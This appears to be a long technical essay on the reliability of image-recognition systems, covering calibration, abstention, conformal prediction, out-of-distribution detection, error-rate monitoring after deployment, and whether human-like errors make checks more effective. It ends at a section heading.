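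*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that calibration is always relative to a class of tests. It treats forecasts as prices for bets, and a forecaster passes if a sceptic with limited information can't exploit those prices. At 99% confidence, a ticket that pays one dollar if the answer is wrong should cost one cent. A sceptic who sees only the road program's scores might buy all 10,000 tickets for 100 dollars and win 100 dollars back, so the program is calibrated against this sceptic. But it is badly miscalibrated against a sceptic who can also see whether it is dark, because that sceptic would buy only the 200 tickets for night scenes, paying two dollars and winning 100.

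*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) similarly describes probabilities as predictions that are useful when they are calibrated on certain sets. This raises the reference class problem again, because Clear might be calibrated on every group its engineers think of, such as dark or rainy scenes, and still be overconfident on a group of pictures that nobody has a word for.

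### Declining to answer

A system abstains when it declines to answer, or passes the case to someone else, because its confidence is below a threshold. Chow showed in 1970 that such a threshold is the best rule once we know how bad abstaining is compared with making an error, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts. If an error is 50 times as bad as asking a person, the system should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 98%. The rule assumes that the confidence score equals that chance.

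Engineers judge abstention by plotting the error rate on answered cases against the share of cases answered. Suppose three systems each get 500 of 10,000 cases wrong and answer the cases they are most confident about first. In the first system, the errors are spread evenly across all confidence levels. In the second, the errors are the 500 least confident answers. In the third, 400 of the errors are the least confident answers and the other 100 are the most confident.

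| Share of cases answered | Errors spread evenly | All 500 errors at the bottom | 400 at the bottom, 100 at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 5% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

A little abstention greatly lowers the error rate of the system with 100 errors among its most confident answers. But as the system abstains more, its error rate on the cases it still answers rises again, because the remaining errors are the ones it is most confident about. If non-human errors are mostly made with high confidence, a stricter threshold will send people many cases the system would have got right, while the system still makes the absurd mistakes.

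On ordinary pictures, confidence scores separate correct answers from errors fairly well. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* cites a 2017 result in which a network answered 60% of ImageNet cases with a 2% error rate, where an answer counted as correct if any of five guesses was right. According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), the same researchers, Geifman and El-Yaniv, also found a way to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate on answered cases below a set limit with high probability. But the limit only restricts how often the network errs, so a few absurd errors can still pass.

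Better calibration does little to improve this sorting. Most recalibration methods stretch or shrink the scores but leave their order nearly unchanged, so the system still declines nearly the same cases. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before softmax, greatly improved the ECE but barely brought the curve closer to a perfect ordering. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most because it changes the order, but it does little when all five confidently give the same absurd answer. The curve moved further from the ideal when Rabanser and Papernot corrupted the pictures more heavily or used tissue images from another hospital.

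Still, confidence can catch some non-human errors, as the simulated review of uncertain pairs in the face-matching study suggests.

### A list of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction is a way to turn confidence scores into a guarantee. The program outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set contains the right label at least, say, 90% of the time. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, describe several versions. The simplest has four steps:

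1. Engineers set aside *n* labelled pictures that played no part in training, for example 999.
2. They score each picture by how little confidence the network had in the true label. The score is 1 minus that confidence, so a high score means the network did badly.
3. They sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses they will tolerate. With α at 10%, this is the 900th score. Suppose it is 0.93.
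4. For a new picture, the program outputs every label whose score would be 0.93 or less, which means every label with a confidence of at least 0.07.

For the picture with confidences of 0.81 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 each for hat and mug, the program would output "cat or dog". The list tends to be longer when the network is less confident.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new picture could swap places with any of the 999 held-out ones without changing the probabilities. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label. This argument works for any network, however strange its methods, including those that nobody understands, but pictures from a camera in a new city may not be exchangeable with the held-out ones.

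Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee concerns the average over all pictures. Fillioux and colleagues tested 17 large pretrained vision models, and in their main ImageNet comparison the sets contained the right label the guaranteed 90% of the time. In the worst category, the rate was only 40% to 56%, depending on the model and the version of the method. For DINOv2-G, a very accurate model whose sets had 1.18 labels on average, it fell to 24%. Some of this is chance, since ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per category and the worst of 1,000 categories will always look bad, but chance alone would hardly lower 90% to 24%.

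The guarantee allows confident, absurd errors. If a network gives "gibbon" 99% for a picture of a panda, "panda" gets at most 1%, and the program outputs a set containing only "gibbon", which looks like certainty to a user. The set can omit the correct label for up to a tenth of pictures without breaking the guarantee, and those pictures could all be of pandas.

Engineers could demand fewer misses, but they would need more held-out pictures. To guarantee that the set contains the right label 99.99% of the time, they need at least 9,999. With fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, and the program has to output every label. The sets will also become very large if the network sometimes gives the true label almost no confidence.

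The promise often fails when the images change. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that sets missed their target even on ImageNet-V2, a collection built to match ImageNet as closely as possible. Fillioux and colleagues got better results with a version that adds up the labels' confidence scores, starting with the highest. It came close to 90% on several altered versions of ImageNet, but only by making the sets longer. With the model CLIP, the sets averaged 19 labels, compared with about eight for the simple version. A list that long does warn a user that the model is uncertain, which could help a radiologist with time to spare, but a car moving at 50 km/h could do little in response except brake.

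### ImageNet-A

The hardest test for confidence scores and abstention is a picture that people find easy and a network gets absurdly wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 such photographs in a dataset called ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They chose 200 ImageNet categories so different that confusing any two would be a glaring mistake, like calling a Persian cat a candle. They downloaded photographs for each category and discarded any that either of two versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly or gave more than 15% confidence in the right label. They then picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the automatic filter and 80 were included in the dataset.

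The graduate students who built ImageNet-A estimated their own accuracy on it at about 90%. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% right, and the best network in the study, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, got 28.2%. Networks labeled swimming alligators in different pictures as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The researchers selected the pictures for failure, so these figures don't measure how often networks fail in ordinary use. But pictures chosen to fool ResNet-50 also fooled the other networks, so the errors are not peculiar to one network. Object detectors have the same weakness. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) shows one making egregious errors with high confidence on unaltered photographs.

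Abstention can't make a network useful when it is right only 2.2% of the time. Even if its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it would have to abstain on almost 98% of the pictures to avoid all errors. If it answered a tenth of them, 78% of those answers would be wrong. At best, its confidence would fall as far as its accuracy, and it would pass nearly every picture to a person.

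The confidence of older networks doesn't fall enough to match their drop in accuracy. Hekler and colleagues compared three established designs, including ResNet, with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ImageNet-A, the calibration of the older networks became much worse. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the newer ones stayed about the same, and ConvNeXt's improved slightly. *M-PFT* (2026) reports low calibration errors for vision-language models too. Averaged over ImageNet-A and three other altered versions of ImageNet, the ECE was 3.9% for the original model and 2.0% after the paper's proposed additional training.

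The best evidence that confidence scores can catch non-human errors is that some current networks, when shown pictures chosen to provoke absurd mistakes, lower their confidence roughly in line with their accuracy. But an average can hide individual mistakes made with 99% confidence, and the reason for the good result is not very reassuring.

The newer networks are underconfident on ordinary pictures. ConvNeXt gets 86.2% of ImageNet right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer gets 81.8% right with an ECE of 0.038. Hekler and colleagues explain that unfamiliar pictures tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the underconfidence. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary pictures to 0.016 but made its calibration worse on ImageNet-A, which a test on ordinary pictures alone would have missed.

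### When conditions change

Networks trained for medicine don't seem to have this accidental protection. When Hekler and colleagues added blur, noise and black corners to photographs of skin, both calibration and accuracy got worse, even in the newer networks. The researchers suspect that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on enormous numbers of similar pictures, which medical researchers rarely have.

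A hospital also can't rely on another hospital's experience to choose a calibration method. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ranked seven methods on eye photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays, using eight vision-language models. They then repeated the ranking on other collections of the same kinds of image. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. The average over 30 comparisons was −0.06, and none showed a significant positive correlation. With only seven methods, a moderate correlation could easily have missed significance, but an average so close to zero suggests that the rankings had little relation to each other.

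Models that answer questions about pictures in words have a more basic problem, because their confidence may not fall when their accuracy does. When Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, gradually added noise to the part of a picture that contained the answer, accuracy fell sharply but average confidence hardly moved. They then trained a model with rewards for lowering its confidence when noise hid the evidence. This addresses noise, but engineers would have to identify what else might mislead the model before they could train it to respond to those problems too.

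Models that abstain based on such confidence leave many questions unanswered. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested twelve open models on five sets of questions about images. They measured the largest share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%, a very loose limit for anything dangerous. The models were right 61% of the time on average, so a confidence score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have let them answer roughly 76% of the questions. The best single method, which samples ten answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ, let them answer 46%.

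Asking the models directly was worse. When they stated their confidence as a number, they could answer only 28% of the questions within the limit. Showing a model its own answer and reading off the probability it gave to "true" raised the share to 45%, and this method improved with model size. Combining methods according to answer length raised it to 48%. Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method is good enough for safe deployment. They did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

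### Switching the broad category

None of these methods treats absurd errors differently from ordinary ones. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) try to find non-human errors specifically and correct them without asking a person.

Their pipeline starts with an ordinary ResNet-50, which gives a probability to every label. An error detector built from decision trees uses these probabilities to predict whether the top answer is wrong. If it predicts an error, an error-type classifier, also built from decision trees, predicts whether the error is human-like or non-human. The pipeline keeps the top answer if the predicted error is human-like. If the predicted error is non-human, the pipeline instead chooses the most probable label from the other broad category. For example, if the network gives "beagle" 0.40, "Siamese cat" 0.35 and "pug"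 0.25, the pipeline normally answers "beagle", but it answers "Siamese cat" if it predicts a non-human error. The extra steps take a tenth of a millisecond per picture, and the ResNet-50 needs no retraining.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested the pipeline on three image collections. They counted an error as non-human if the answer was in the wrong broad category. The first collection has photographs of 37 breeds, grouped into cats and dogs. ISIC-2018 has skin lesions with seven diagnoses, grouped into benign and malignant. SICAPv2 has prostate tissue that is either benign or one of three grades of cancer.

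| | Cats and dogs | Skin lesions | Prostate tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 18,500 | 1,512 | 2,122 |
| "Non-human" errors before | 1,843 | 220 | 191 |
| "Non-human" errors after | 1,702 | 145 | 167 |
| Reduction | 7.7% | 34.1% | 12.6% |
| Exact label right before | 76.9% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| Exact label right after | 77.6% | 83.5% | 69.2% |

Results improved on all three collections, though the error detector was weak. The scores in the paper imply that it caught about 28% of the network's errors on cats and dogs, 39% on skin and only 10% on prostate tissue. Between a third and a half of the answers it flagged were right. The pipeline still did more good than harm, partly because the error-type classifier acted as a second filter.

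The largest reduction in errors, 34.1% on skin lesions, came entirely from fewer false alarms. Before correction, the network called 153 benign lesions malignant and 67 malignant lesions benign. Afterwards, there were 75 false alarms and 70 missed cancers. Fewer false alarms spare patients worry and unnecessary biopsies. The three additional missed cancers could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the pipeline detected more cancers. If a missed cancer does more than 26 times as much harm as a false alarm, the correction made the system worse on these images.

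Human-like errors on skin lesions rose from 94 to 105. The increase came entirely from benign lesions that received the wrong benign label, while confusions between types of skin cancer fell from 30 to 27. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates welcome the increase because, they argue, the pipeline turned dangerous errors into milder ones. They give the example of a malignant lesion called benign, but their skin lesion counts don't support it. On prostate tissue, the pipeline did work as they describe. Missed cancers fell from 136 to 115, and some cancers that the network had missed now got the wrong grade instead. False alarms also fell, from 55 to 52.

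A simpler approach achieved most of the pipeline's improvement on skin lesions. A ResNet-50 trained only to separate benign from malignant lesions was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the pipeline and 85.5% for the original network.

It is also unclear how many of these errors were non-human, because the labels reflect how severe a mistake is, and nobody checked whether people would make it on the same picture. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that people may make some of the skin errors too, and say they aim to reduce harmful ones. An early melanoma can look much like a harmless mole, so a competent dermatologist might miss it. Conversely, hardly anyone would mistake a Saint Bernard for a Chihuahua, but the pipeline would classify that error as human-like because both are dogs.

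The main obstacle, which better labels would not remove, is that the error detector and the error-type classifier receive only the network's probabilities, not the picture. If the network assigns a picture of a cat exactly the same probabilities as a picture of an obvious dog, any rule based on those probabilities must treat both answers the same way.

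## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and monitoring a system in use

A rule that uses only a network's final probabilities ignores other information about the picture. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors can also check the picture itself, or the network's intermediate computations, for signs that the input is unfamiliar, so that the system can decline to answer. Here "out-of-distribution" has its usual meaning of unlike the training images, not the meaning Xu and colleagues gave it.

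An input can be unfamiliar because it shows something that fits none of the system's labels, such as a bridge given to a classifier of sled dogs. It can also show a familiar thing in new conditions, such as a husky in a cartoon, which still has a correct label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that engineers often want a system to cope with new conditions rather than reject them. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner would rather have a program that still works than one that flags every scan.

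### Three kinds of score

The simplest detector uses the confidence in the top answer, just as abstention does. Hendrycks (2016) showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that this confidence tends to be lower for errors and unfamiliar inputs than for correct answers. But this method can fail badly, as when a network trained on handwritten digits classified random noise as a digit with 91% confidence.

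Other detectors measure distance. Just before its final step, a network has reduced the picture to a list of numbers called features, often a thousand or more. Pictures of huskies usually produce similar lists, which cluster around an average. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new picture lies from that cluster:

*d*(*x*, *c*) = (φ(*x*) − μ_*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ_*c*)

Here φ(*x*) is the feature list of picture *x*, μ_*c* is the average list for label *c*, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The detector computes the distance for every label and keeps the smallest. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a picture lies 5 above the average on both, the first feature contributes 25 and the second only 0.25, because a deviation of 5 is unusual for the first but ordinary for the second.

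A third approach trains a model to estimate how probable each picture is among the familiar ones, and flags improbable pictures. Li and colleagues object that detection depends on how much more probable the picture would be if it came from somewhere else. They give an example in which familiar numbers cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Given one number of each kind, a detector using this model would pick out the unfamiliar one 86% of the time. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 would raise that to 92%, because it rates larger numbers as less probable. Researchers call this percentage the AUROC, and guessing gives 50%.

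### Benchmark results

Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures, then report how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight ImageNet-trained classifiers they compared. The table gives the result of the best detector for each of six collections.

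| Collection of unfamiliar pictures | Share accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in use, because a user cannot pick the best one for unfamiliar pictures that have yet to arrive. Even a detector with a good result can raise many false alarms. If ten of every 10,000 pictures were unfamiliar, a detector with the NINCO result would catch about eight of them but would also reject about 500 familiar pictures.

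The hardest collection is 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that had the wrong label and show nothing on ImageNet's list. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, which ImageNet's labellers had accepted as an electric ray. A network that accepts the barb as familiar is making much the same mistake as they did. Rozumnyi and colleagues got better results from models that compare pictures with text by giving them names of things outside ImageNet's list. The best system still accepted 51% of the pictures as familiar when a language model suggested names of lookalikes, but only 6% when it was given the correct names of everything in the collection. The system could recognise most of the unfamiliar things once somebody had named them, but engineers cannot name a danger they have not thought of.

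Reported scores can also be too high because researchers tuned the detector on the same kind of unfamiliar pictures they tested it on. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, trained detectors on half of a collection of unfamiliar pictures, then tested them on the other half and on a separate collection. One detector, used with networks trained on CIFAR-100, had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. Its average AUROC fell from 94.5% on the first test to 74.7% on the second, below the 80.8% scored by a simple formula that needs no unfamiliar pictures for training.

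A detector's performance also depends on how engineers trained the network. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that no detector was best for all of them. Detection improved as the networks' accuracy rose to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, but training methods that raised accuracy further made detection slightly worse on average. A company that retrains its network for higher accuracy therefore has to test its detector again.

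### Why no detector works everywhere

Li and colleagues think these difficulties have a common cause. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them, and an aeroplane may have enough of the dog features for the network to confidently label it a dog. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

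Adding a label for "anything else" helps only if engineers can predict what will turn up. In one test, a network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then gave that label to bottles and cans, but not to hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Training a network to give low-confidence answers for a wide range of pictures outside its categories usually improved detection, but it lowered accuracy on familiar objects in new conditions by more than ten percentage points.

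Mathematical results also support this. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that no method can learn from familiar examples alone to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar input. This is unsurprising when some inputs could be either familiar or unfamiliar, but under certain conditions it is true even when the two groups never overlap.

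Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They show that detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always at least a known distance apart. The detector can then accept only inputs that are closer than that to a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. However, it may need a huge number of examples. If the range of each feature is divided into ten parts, two features make 100 cells to fill with examples, and ten features make ten billion. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real pictures are more orderly than the worst case. That seems plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on pictures from a new city.

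### Unfamiliar, hard for people, or wrong

A detector could be perfect at recognising unfamiliar inputs and still let through the errors at issue here. Whether an input is unlike the training data, whether people find it hard, and whether the system gets it wrong are separate matters:

| Input | Unlike the training data | Hard for people | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat in a brightened photograph, labelled "cat" | Yes | No | No |
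| An ordinary husky, labelled "husky" | No | Yes, for most | No |
| A bridge, labelled "malamute" | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pedestrian in good light whom Clear misses | No | No | Yes |

A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would flag the bridge. It would also flag the cat, though this would bring no benefit, and would not flag Clear's miss, because nothing about the scene is unusual.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should detect the system's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. They gradually brightened the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. A network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, with no obvious point at which the pictures became unfamiliar. The network labelled one cat correctly at every step but mislabelled a frog even in the unaltered picture. They add that asking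 people which pictures are unfamiliar doesn't solve the problem, because the pictures that are difficult for people may not be the same as those that are difficult for the network.

Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known origin of each picture. When the unfamiliar pictures showed things outside the network's list of categories, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed a larger share when the pictures showed familiar things in altered form.

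Even the 7% depends on the tests containing many unfamiliar pictures. A network might get 630 of 10,000 familiar pictures wrong. If engineers add 10,000 pictures of things outside its list, it gets all of those wrong too, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If they add only 100, which is closer to ordinary use, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

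Real detectors differ greatly in how well they find errors. Krumpl and colleagues tested GRAM, which compares activity throughout the network with the activity that training images produce. It separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of about 90%. On familiar pictures alone, it separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 50.03%, which is no better than chance. The network's confidence scored about 85% on that task, but it was poor at distinguishing errors on familiar pictures from unfamiliar pictures, since confidence tends to be low for both. Engineers could use the two methods together, but a familiar picture that gets a confident wrong answer would still pass both checks.

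More elaborate methods have not solved this. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared methods from several fields and found none that beat plain confidence across a range of realistic causes of failure. The comparison is four years old, but results from Krumpl and colleagues suggest that methods designed to recognise unfamiliar pictures are still often poor at finding errors.

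The aviation paper *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications, because no training set can cover every view a pilot might have of a runway. It proposes defining the term by how models perform on an input, and one of its conditions for a familiar input is that different models give similar predictions. But networks often share errors, so they may agree on a wrong answer.

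The European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes three things to monitor while a system runs: its input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. Methods exist for monitoring the input and output. For the internal representation, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the features the model has been shown to rely on are present, and discarding the prediction if they are not. These features can be missing even when the image looks valid and the model's answer is confident.

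This method comes closest to catching Clear's misses. If Clear reported an empty road when none of the features it normally uses to recognise one were present, a monitor could detect the mismatch. But the method depends on knowing which features matter, and it cannot help if those features are present and misleading. For example, if a classifier recognises malamutes by the snow around them, the monitor would not flag a husky in snow that the classifier labelled a malamute.

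### Watching the error rate

Engineers can also monitor a system over weeks and months. Inputs are the easiest thing to track. If a hospital's scans become darker on average, software can detect the change without any data on diagnoses. But the change may be harmless, and Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) warn in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that unnecessary alarms cause delays and expense. They recommend raising an alarm only when the error rate itself has risen by more than a set tolerance.

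Doing this continuously requires some care. Suppose engineers test a stable system every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use a sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone looks. It computes an upper bound on the error rate before release, *U*, and keeps updating a lower bound on the average error rate since release, *L*. The alarm sounds when

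*L* > *U* + tolerance

If *U* is 1.2% and the tolerance is one percentage point, the alarm sounds once the evidence puts the average error rate above 2.2%.

Because *L* concerns the average since release, it can be slow to reflect a recent decline after a long good record. If a system has an error rate of 1% for 100 weeks and 5% from then on, its average takes another 43 weeks to exceed 2.2%, even before allowing for chance. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. This procedure will eventually give false alarms, so engineers have to decide how often they can tolerate them.

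All these tests need the correct answers, which may arrive late or never. Researchers in the MASAI trial waited up to two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. If Clear misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb in time, nobody will record an error.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true answers needed by using a second model to supply provisional ones. In the simplest version,

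estimated error rate = provisional error rate on unlabelled inputs + (true error rate − provisional error rate) on labelled inputs

Suppose the second model's answers imply that a detector got 2% of 10,000 new pictures wrong. People then label another 200 pictures and find that the detector got 5% of them wrong, while the second model's answers imply 2% for the same 200. The estimate of the detector's error rate is then 2% + (5% − 2%), or 5%. This correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, so the monitoring system can raise an alarm sooner. If both models make the same mistakes on some kinds of picture, only the 200 labelled pictures can reveal those mistakes.

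Some methods can monitor a system after release without knowing the correct answers. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models as a sign that performance has worsened, and report few false alarms when a change is harmless. This approach would be the wrong choice for detecting errors that many networks share. Zhang and colleagues object that earlier label-free methods give guarantees only under assumptions about the model's calibration, which are hard to check. Methods for predicting accuracy on changed data have also been hard to compare, because their developers tested them differently. *ODP-Bench* (2025) now provides a common test with 29 image datasets and ten methods.

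Monitoring also has to restart when the system changes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat retraining as a repair, after which engineers must retest whatever it may have affected. They also note that people rarely record how much a system has been used. Without that record, ten reported misses in a month could mean a miss rate of one in a hundred or one in a million, depending on whether the cars passed a thousand pedestrians or ten million.

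### Falling back in time

An alarm is useful only if there is a safe way to respond to it. Rabanser and colleagues describe the safe modes that systems in aviation and nuclear power switch to when uncertainty passes a threshold. A landing system can discard its estimate and leave the approach to the pilots. A car can slow down, but stopping suddenly in a tunnel creates a new danger. If a detector rejects 5% of ordinary pictures, the car can't stop at every rejection.

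A monitor in a car also has little time to decide. If it compares images over two seconds, the car travels 28 metres in the meantime at 50 km/h. A radiologist can spend another ten minutes on a doubtful scan, so the same monitor might be adequate in a hospital.

Checks on individual inputs can prevent harm when the input looks strange or the system's confidence drops. A test for changed inputs can also give warning before anyone is hurt, if the change is visible in the data. A sequential test of the error rate, however, can give warning only after errors have occurred. If a person or another system corrects those errors in time, engineers can learn from them without anyone being hurt. For example, a driver who brakes for someone Clear has missed prevents the accident and gives engineers the correct answer for that input.

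Without such a backup, if the system confidently misses an object on an ordinary street, monitoring will reveal the error only after it causes harm, if at all. An increase in rare harms is especially hard to notice because a single fleet or hospital may have too few cases in a year to show it.

### Checks built for human mistakes

Pedestrian detectors are therefore safer with a check on each case, but most existing checks were designed to catch human mistakes. Schneier and Sanders argue that these checks suit human mistakes partly because people tend to know when a question is beyond them. Someone who struggles with calculus will often answer "I don't know". Language models, they say, make mistakes more evenly across subjects and state absurdly wrong answers as confidently as correct ones.

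Schneier and Sanders suggest making AI mistakes more human-like and building checks that suit machines. Developers already train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and they could penalise unintelligible mistakes more heavily than others. As a check, a user can ask a model the same question many times in different words and combine the answers, which a human expert would not tolerate for long. Schneier and Sanders also want to limit decision-making AI systems to uses that suit their actual abilities.

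Only some of this carries over to vision. Vision systems' errors do cluster, but often around things people would not think of, such as noise that leads a system to label everything "knife", or reflective strips on a pedestrian's clothes. Their confidence is sometimes useful, since some newer networks become less confident on pictures chosen to provoke absurd errors. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent of rewording a question is altering the picture slightly and checking whether the answer changes. Guérin and colleagues mention a detector of deliberate attacks that works this way.

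Making a vision system's mistakes more human-like could make them easier to anticipate but also harder for a person to catch, a drawback that Schneier and Sanders do not discuss. Some of the best safeguards against human error work because they fail differently from the person they check. For example, a count of surgical instruments and sponges does not depend on the surgeon's memory.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI assistant can improve laboratory safety if its errors differ from the researcher's. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an assistant independently notices 70%, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). An assistant that fails a test with a 70% pass mark may therefore still make a laboratory much safer. Radpour's argument depends on the two failing independently, which the example assumes but does not test.

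How much this assumption matters is clear from a better detector, which misses 1% of hazards and has a human checker who misses 10%. Among 10,000 hazards, the detector misses 100 and the checker 1,000. What remains depends on how many hazards they both miss:

| How the misses are related | Missed by both | Share of all hazards |
|---|---|---|
| The checker sees everything the detector misses | 0 | 0% |
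| Independent | 10 | 0.1% |
| Half of the detector's misses are shared | 50 | 0.5% |
| All of the detector's misses are shared | 100 | 1% |

If the checker misses every hazard the detector misses, it adds nothing, even though it detects 90% of hazards. With this checker, a detector that misses 2% of hazards independently of it would leave 0.2% undetected. A detector that misses only 1% but shares all its misses with the checker would leave 1% undetected, five times as many.

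Two machines are less likely to fail independently. Pan and colleagues report that copies of the same model fail together so often that multiplying their failure rates gives the wrong joint failure rate. This also matters when AI systems check other AI systems. Many OOD detectors share this weakness because they use features from the network they are meant to check. If a dog and a cat produce the same features, the network will confuse them and the detector will not flag anything unusual. A separate sensor such as radar may be a better check because it does not depend on how a person looks to a camera.

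People can also come to share a machine's failures, even if they see quite differently from it. Radpour considers it most dangerous when a person accepts whatever the AI reports. Suppose the driver looks at the road only half the time, independently of what the detector misses, and still overlooks 10% of hazards while looking. The driver then misses 55% of all hazards, and the share that both miss rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. A driver who never looks up misses all of them, so the car is only as safe as its detector, which misses 1%.

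## Whether seeing as people do makes a system safer on new inputs

When nobody is watching the road, a detector has to cope alone with scenes its engineers never tested. The best practical argument for human-like vision concerns those scenes. It treats human-likeness as a sign that a system will keep working, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers can test a system in only a small share of the conditions it will meet.
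2. Human vision has worked for a very long time in a great variety of conditions.
3. A system that sees as people do on tested images will also see as they do on untested ones.
4. Such a system will therefore probably succeed in most untested conditions where people succeed.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because the possible combinations of conditions multiply so quickly. The second has some experimental support. Xu and colleagues found that people's accuracy varied less from one kind of distortion to another than the models' did. People got gradually worse as pictures deteriorated, while models did unexpectedly well on some distortions and very badly on others. But people achieved the human record partly by moving their heads, looking twice and knowing that a child may follow a ball into the road. A program that copied only their judgements of single photographs would reproduce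 only part of that record. The record also includes failures, such as drivers not seeing pedestrians in fog.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose people can handle 95 of 100 new conditions and an ordinary detector can handle 70. A detector that stayed human-like in all 100 would handle 95. If it stayed human-like in only one condition in five and performed like an ordinary detector in the rest, it would handle about 75. A detector that was not at all human-like but handled 80 would then be safer.

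A likeness score, like an error rate, applies only to the kinds of images tested. Likeness might still carry over to new kinds of images better than accuracy does if the system agrees with people because it uses the same features. But different features can produce the same answers, which Xu and colleagues suggest may explain why CNNs resembled people on mildly distorted pictures but not on badly distorted ones. Shape and texture usually go together, so a network that relies on texture can agree with people who rely on shape until a strong distortion separates shape from texture.

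### Similar concepts and similar errors

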